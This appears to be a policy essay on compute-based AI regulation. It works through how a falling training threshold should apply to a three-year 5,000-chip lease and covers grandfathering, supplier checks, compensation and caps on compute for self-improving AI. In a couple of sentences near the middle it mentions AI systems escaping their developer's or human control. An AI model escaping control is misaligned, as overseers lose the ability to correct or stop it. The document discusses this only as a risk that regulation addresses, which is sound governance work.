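A threshold that adjusts itself first needs a public measure of training efficiency. The measure should estimate how much efficiency has improved since a fixed date. It should cover training runs close to the threshold in size and use tests related to the dangers that concern lawmakers. Researchers would publish the method and the range of error but keep some test questions secret so developers couldn't train for them. An independent group could do the calculations, as long as an official remained responsible for the result.

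Public data won't be enough, because companies keep their best methods to themselves. The regulator would need confidential access to developers' compute counts and to their experiments comparing new methods with old ones at the same scale. Many developers already run these experiments for their own planning. Heim and Koessler warn that publishing the results could reveal a company's progress and intensify competition. Bommasani and colleagues think companies can give a government sensitive commercial information at little risk if the government keeps it secure.

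One named official or agency should make the decision. It would normally follow the formula, within the cap and the floor, and would have to explain any departure in writing. Bommasani and colleagues add that the law should allow the metric to change as well as the number. If training compute stops predicting capability, even an up-to-date FLOP threshold will be useless. Changing a metric can take years, as it did for the computer export controls of the 1990s.

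The dates should be fixed too. The agency might publish its efficiency estimate every January and the new threshold in March, to take effect in September. If it missed the March deadline, the capped formula would set the threshold. An emergency power like the one in MIRI's draft could cover sudden discoveries, provided that each change made under it expired unless a second body confirmed it.

Finally, there has to be a way to appeal. A developer should be able to argue that its model is safe despite the compute used to train it, as it can in the EU. Anyone affected should also be able to challenge the efficiency estimate, including people who think the threshold is too high, because developers will usually argue that it is too low and have more money to make their case. The duty to notify could continue during an appeal, since it takes little effort. It is harder to decide whether heavier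 duties should wait, because a developer that wins a delay may release the weights before the appeal ends.

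## Which rule should govern a compute contract that is still running?

A regulator that keeps lowering a threshold also has to decide which threshold applies to contracts signed before each change. The choice matters most for long contracts, because the customer can keep starting new training runs with better methods without signing a new one.

### A three-year lease of 5,000 chips

Suppose a company leases 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three years. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and the company achieves 40 per cent of that. A 90-day training run then uses about 1.56 × 10^25 FLOP, and the lease is long enough for twelve such runs. At $2 per chip-hour, the price Epoch AI assumed for DeepSeek's training, the lease costs $240,000 a day, or $21.6 million per run and about $263 million in total.

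Suppose also that lawmakers want to cover any run that achieves what 10^26 FLOP would have achieved on the day the company signed the contract. To do this, the regulator divides a physical threshold by g each year.

| g per year | When a 90-day run reaches the threshold | Runs covered, out of 12 | Last run, in signing-date terms (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | after 55 months, when the lease is over | 0 | 4.7 × 10^25 |
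| 3 | after 20 months | 5 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| 60 | after 5 to 6 months | 10 | not meaningful, since this rate can't last three years |

If g were about 2, only the last run would reach the threshold. The table assumes that g stays constant, that all the chips work on one model at a time, and that the company adopts new methods as soon as the field does but never during a run.

It also leaves out post-training. If reasoning training improved each model as much as tripling its compute would, the company would reach the threshold after about eight months at a g of 3. With the tenfold gain that Epoch AI estimated for o1, the first model would already exceed the threshold on some maths and science tests. A company that trained a single model for 19 months would use 10^26 physical FLOP even if methods did not improve.

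Lawmakers could choose among at least five rules for this lease.

| Rule | Supplier | Customer | Regulator | Who pays | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full grandfathering | Keeps supplying | Proves when it signed | Keeps a list of exempt contracts | The public, by bearing the risk | Every run that only the new threshold would cover |
| Grandfathering with an end date | Keeps supplying | Complies from the end date | Chooses the date | The public at first, then the customer | Runs that start before the date |
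| Use-based trigger | Keeps supplying | Counts and reports each new run | Publishes the threshold and checks reports | The customer | Unreported runs and runs below the threshold |
| Supply on condition of reporting and testing | Stops if the customer has no valid certificate | Reports and tests as the certificate requires | Issues certificates | The customer, and the supplier for its checks | Abilities that tests miss, and runs split between suppliers |
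| Suspension or termination with compensation | Stops supplying | Gives up the chips, at least for a time | Gives the order and pays | Taxpayers | Models the customer already has, and the chips' next user |

### What happened to exempt power plants

Under full grandfathering, the lease would remain subject to a physical threshold of 10^26 FLOP for all three years. At a g of 3, a new customer would face a threshold of about 5 × 10^24 FLOP by month 33, a twentieth of the old one. To get the most capable model from the exempt lease, the company would wait about 25 months and then train one model for the remaining 11. That run would use 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP, well under the old threshold, but would be equivalent to 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP at signing-date efficiency.

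Congress made a similar choice about power plants. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 required new plants to meet federal emission standards but left existing ones mostly to the states, which often set looser standards. Lawmakers expected the old plants to close eventually, but the exemption gave owners a reason to keep them, because a replacement needed expensive pollution controls. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993), in *Differential Environmental Regulation*, studied 44 electric utilities and found that the stricter treatment of new plants had slowed the replacement of old ones, but they found no clear rise in total emissions as a result.

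Few customers would keep H100s for decades, since newer chips soon make them uneconomic. However, the legal advantage of an old compute contract grows much faster than a power plant's did. Once the threshold for everyone else has fallen twentyfold, other developers may pay extra for exempt capacity, and the original customer has a reason to extend the lease or sublet the capacity.

The power plant exemption also led to decades of litigation, because an owner could lose it by modifying a plant in a way that raised emissions. Duke Energy had rebuilt parts of its coal-fired units so that they could run for more hours a day, and argued that they emitted no more per hour than before. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could look at yearly emissions instead. A compute customer could raise its use of the chips from 40 to 50 per cent, or replace them with faster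 ones, while the contract still lists 5,000 chips. An exemption would need a limit on total operations. It should also end with any extension or upgrade, and a new customer should have to meet the current threshold, as a new party must under Rule 205-3.

### An end date and the rush to beat it

In 1990 Congress reduced the old plants' advantage by capping sulphur dioxide emissions. The cap applied to 110 of the highest-emitting plants from 1995 and to most others from 2000, regardless of age. By 1990, exempt plants had already had two decades to keep running.

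A regulator could end a compute lease's exemption much sooner, setting the date from the number of chips and an estimate of g. For the 5,000-chip lease, a 20-month exemption would do little harm if g is 3, because no 90-day run would reach the threshold in that time. If g is 60, five of the twelve runs would start above the threshold while the lease was still exempt. Since nobody knows g precisely, a regulator that cares more about missed dangers than unnecessary paperwork would choose a date closer to five months, which would allow little more than time to prepare.

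Announcing any cut-off date encourages people to act before it. When the United States tightened its standards for new diesel engines in 2007, trucking companies brought forward purchases of trucks with the dirtier engines, which they could then use for years. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, found a spike in heavy truck sales just before the change and a matching slump just after.

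Compute customers could move even faster because they can sign a lease before the data centre is finished. By mid-2026, Anthropic had signed many leases that had not yet started. If lawmakers exempted every contract signed before a certain date, they would protect capacity that was not yet running and give other developers a reason to sign for more than they needed.

Lawmakers can discourage this by setting the cut-off at the day they announce the plan. They could also exempt training runs already under way instead of contracts, as export regulators did with computers already on the dock. Customers might then rush to start their longest runs, perhaps with less preparation than usual, so a deadline for finishing exempt runs would help. For the 5,000-chip lease, 90 days would be enough to finish any run of the usual length.

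### A duty on each new run

A use-based trigger applies the threshold in force when a run starts, regardless of when the contract was signed. If g is 3, the company's first seven runs would need no notification. Before the eighth, in month 21, the company would have to notify the regulator, protect the model's weights and plan its tests. The supplier would still provide the same chips at the same price.

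Applying the rule in force when each training run starts seems to be the best default for existing contracts, because customers can adopt better training methods each time they start a run. A run in month 21 of a lease is no safer because the lease was signed in an earlier year. This default also gives companies no reason to sign early, and it treats two companies doing the same training on the same day alike. A government can usually justify it as a rule about future conduct.

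The case against it is that the customer may have committed $263 million to a plan that was lawful when it signed. How much the customer loses depends on what the rule requires. Notification costs very little compared with a $21.6 million run. If the regulator required approval and took 30 days to give it, the wait would cost up to $7.2 million in rent, less whatever the customer earned by using the chips for something else. A ban on further large runs would cause a larger loss, although the customer could still train smaller models or run existing ones for its own paying customers. The supplier loses no income as long as the customer can pay.

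Lawmakers would need to define "new run" carefully. If the company started training one model in the first month and never stopped, it could claim that it had never begun a new run. One solution is to compare the model's total training compute to date with the current threshold at regular intervals. At a g of 3, a model trained continuously on all 5,000 chips would reach the falling threshold after about nine months. This comparison slightly overstates the model's ability, because the company did the earlier training with older methods.

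The trigger also has to cover large post-training work, or the customer could avoid it by training a small model and improving it afterwards. It offers little protection against a developer that lies about how much compute it used, unless someone else can check the count.

### What a supplier can check

A cloud supplier could act as that check. Heim and colleagues write that suppliers can secure the models in their data centres, keep records, verify what customers report, and enforce the rules by limiting access. Other industries already do similar work for governments. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, and banks keep records and look for money laundering.

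A supplier can count operations but can't see the customer's code or data. On the 5,000-chip lease, it could confirm the size of a run but not whether the customer had carried out a particular safety test, so it couldn't follow a rule to "make sure the model is tested". It could instead ask the customer for a certificate issued by the regulator, much as an employer checks a driving licence without examining the driver. If a run needed a certificate and the customer had none, the supplier would have to stop the run.

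To make continued supply conditional on reporting and testing, a rule could require the customer to file its plans before a run and obtain a temporary certificate. After testing the model, the customer would need a full certificate to keep running it on the leased chips. Unlike a use-based trigger alone, this rule would also give the supplier a duty and a penalty, so a dishonest customer would have to deceive two parties.

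The check fails if the customer divides a run among several suppliers or owns its data centre. Heim and colleagues want companies that supply their own AI teams to follow the same rules, since a developer could otherwise avoid the check by calling its use internal. They also warn that customers may disguise their workloads, or move to countries with weaker rules unless governments act together. They suggest that "confidential computing" may in future let a customer prove that it ran a test without revealing its data, but this needs more research.

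Making suppliers monitor their customers creates risks as well as paperwork. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that poorly designed controls on computing power could harm privacy and the economy and concentrate power. A high threshold reduces these risks because suppliers don't have to monitor most customers, but if the threshold falls every year, they have to monitor more of them. The supplier's duty could stop at a fixed floor, such as 1,000 chips, even if the developer's own duty continued below it.

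The United States has started to do this but has not finished. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to require American cloud suppliers to identify their foreign customers. President Biden's 2023 order added reports on foreign customers that trained highly capable models. Commerce proposed rules for both in January 2024, but it had not made them final when Trump revoked Biden's order a year later. The revocation removed the main basis for the training reports but left the 2021 order in place. Even if adopted in full, the proposed rules would not have covered an American company leasing chips from an American supplier. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the records to domestic customers that use as much compute as the most advanced models require.

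The export rule on remote access that took effect in November 2026 gives suppliers a new reason to find out who ultimately owns a customer, but knowing the owner does little to help them predict how capable the customer's next model will be.

### Stopping supply, and who pays for it

Many cloud contracts already let the supplier stop providing service. Amazon Web Services' standard customer agreement lets Amazon suspend an account immediately if the customer's use could be unlawful or expose Amazon to liability, and the customer still owes its fees during the suspension. Amazon can also end the agreement to comply with the law or a government request. Google Cloud's standard terms let Google end the agreement if it reasonably believes that continuing a service would break the law.

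These terms mostly protect the supplier. Customers that lease thousands of chips usually negotiate their own contracts and keep the details confidential, so it's hard to know how they divide the cost of a new law. The 90 days' notice in Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX is unusual because it is public.

If a contract doesn't mention new laws, American contract law generally excuses a party when a government order prevents it from performing. An order to switch off the chips would therefore excuse the supplier. A ban on large training runs would leave the lease lawful, so the customer would probably still have to pay. Courts rarely release a customer because a new law has made a deal less profitable.

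Pillsbury, a law firm that advises data-centre developers in California, recommends change-in-law clauses broad enough to cover both a new statute and the regulator's later decisions under it. The advice is about electricity rules, but it also suits a compute threshold that officials adjust every year. The firm also suggests including cost caps or cost-sharing rules, and rights to extend deadlines or terminate, in all of a project's documents, including those with customers and lenders. If the customer can terminate but the supplier still has to repay its lender, the supplier bears the loss.

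For the 5,000-chip lease, the parties could agree that each bears half the rent during a government-ordered pause, and that the customer can add the lost days to the end of the term. A 90-day pause would then cost each of them $10.8 million. They should specify in the clause whether the added days count as an extension that ends an exemption.

Compensation from the government would shift the loss to taxpayers. If a regulator ended the lease in month 20, about 16 months and $117 million of rent would remain. If the supplier then leased the chips to someone else for 25 per cent less, it would lose about $29 million, plus any rent missed while they stood idle. A government could also take over the lease and rent out the chips itself, much as the United States took over suspended Soviet grain contracts in 1980. The customer might have a separate claim for an unfinished training run.

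American courts would often not require any compensation, but offering some could be practical because a supplier that expects to lose $117 million may be slow to report a suspicious customer. Full compensation for every contract would encourage companies to sign risky ones, because taxpayers would cover their losses. Lawmakers could instead pay only for losses that the parties couldn't avoid, and pay less to those who signed after the new rule was foreseeable.

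Termination also removes less danger than one might expect from its cost. The company keeps the models it has trained and can look for another supplier, and the next customer can use the same 5,000 chips for the same kind of run. Unless the government also regulates the new run, it has paid up to $117 million only to change which customer uses the chips. Suspension makes most sense in an emergency, for example when a model has escaped its developer's control and is still running on the supplier's machines.

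Switching off one data centre may not stop an AI system if copies run elsewhere. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports on a bill in Congress that would require AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who supports the bill, says no current law guarantees that these companies can shut down a system that malfunctions or escapes human control.

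### After the lease has ended

Once the three years are over, the company has used the compute and the supplier has its chips back, so no rule about the contract can undo the training. A government can then regulate only the resulting models, for example by setting rules on how the company protects the weights, who may use the models, and any further training. If the company has published the weights, the government has lost most of those options.

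If a threshold falls over time, a regulator that applied the current threshold to old models would spend much of its time on weak ones. At a g of 3, the threshold would be about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP when the lease ended. Each of the twelve models used 1.56 × 10^25 FLOP, so all twelve would exceed it. But the company trained the first one with methods that were three years old by then, and by the measure in this example that model never came near the threshold. The regulator should compare each model with the threshold in force when its training run began, in which case only the last five would exceed it.

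It is therefore sensible to base grandfathering on the date of the training run rather than the date of the contract. The exception is an old model that its developer has since improved. If the company adds reasoning training to its first model in the fourth year, that is a new use, and the regulator can ask for new tests.

The supplier's remaining job is to keep its records. Heim and colleagues note that records can link a model to a real company after an incident. If a supplier deleted its usage data at the end of each lease, the regulator would have only the developer's own account of how large a run was. The duty to keep records should therefore outlast the contract by several years.

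### Limiting what the chips do

In late 2026, lawmakers and researchers proposed a different kind of rule, which limits how developers divide their computing power among activities. Such limits apply to both old and new contracts.

State senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act in California's legislature on 7 December 2026, when its new session opened. (His office's announcement, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, is dated 4 December.) Attorney General Rob Bonta is a sponsor, which in California means an official backer. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the largest developers would publish monthly reports on how much compute they use for safety work and for advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would check them. The bill would also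 cap the share of compute a company can devote to recursive self-improvement and require companies to wait before using new models internally to train others. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter.

Early accounts of the bill differ on whether those limits would apply automatically. A day later, Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) said the emergency office could impose them only after regulatory findings, when AI was advancing fast enough that it could threaten security or developers' control of their systems. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* likewise reports that the state would first have to make findings and consider less burdensome options. If these two accounts are right, developers would have to report from the start but might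 never face a cap.

Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but didn't name them. It would almost certainly not apply to a small company with 5,000 H100s. If one of the five labs held the lease, the chips would count toward its total no matter when the lab signed.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how such a report could work:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the hours used, who ran it, and the code or model involved.
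2. It converts different chips into a common unit and sorts the work into categories, such as serving customers, research that improves capabilities, and other research.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of around 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as not improving capabilities.
4. An outside auditor checks the report.

In their example, capabilities work takes 66 per cent of a company's compute without a limit and 20 per cent with one. If the 5,000 leased chips were all the company had, a 20 per cent cap would leave it 1,000 for this work, and a 90-day run would take 450 days. But a company with 25,000 such chips in total could use all 5,000 leased chips for training and stay within the cap. A cap on the share of compute therefore limits the company as a whole and may not affect a particular contract.

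Dean and Larsen think their basic method isn't robust enough against companies that try to cheat, but that extra checks could keep the error to about 6 per cent. Two of the evasions that worry them most are using outside compute that doesn't appear in the logs and labelling capabilities research as something else. A cloud supplier's invoices would reveal a lease that the customer had left out, but not mislabelled research, because the work looks much the same to a supplier whatever its label.

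The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* avoids some of the labelling problem by setting minimums. Companies might have to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to run models for outside customers, and at least 25 per cent for safety research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. A company would gain little by hiding capabilities research in the published share, because its competitors could read it. The remaining 5 per cent of the 5,000-chip lease would be 250 chips, which would take almost five years to finish a run that takes all 5,000 chips 90 days. The company could still earn money from the other chips, so it would be more likely to keep paying its rent than under a ban on using them. It could try to get around the minimums, for example by having an outside firm generate training data and send it back, so the proposal would forbid companies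 to buy such data.

The same proposal includes a time-based alternative, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if its training had ended at least nine months earlier. A company could sell a model from the 5,000-chip lease immediately, but it could have finished three newer models by the time it was allowed to use that one for AI research.

Other proposals range from incentives to bans. IFP, a Washington think tank, would first set thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks. The government would encourage developers that crossed them to move compute to serving customers or to safety work. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports on a separate California package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill planned by Congressman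 Ro Khanna that would ban self-improving AI nationally until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties. Under a ban, a customer that had leased chips mainly for automated research would need another use for them, and its contract terms would determine who bore the loss.

A cap on shares doesn't remove the need to track efficiency. At a g of 3, a fixed 20 per cent of the same chips does three times as much useful work each year as the year before. To hold that work steady, the emergency office would have to cut the share by about 24 per cent every quarter, from 20 per cent to 15.2, then 11.5, then 8.8. New chips would require larger cuts.

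But unlike a training threshold, a cap on research compute could also lower g. In Tadepalli's model, progress depends on compute raised to the power of 0.45. If every developer cut its research compute from 66 to 20 per cent of its total compute and nothing else changed, progress would slow to about 58 per cent of its former pace, and a g of 3 would fall to about 1.9. The quarterly cut needed would then be about 15 per cent. A cap on five companies would have a smaller effect, because those companies could still adopt methods that others discovered.
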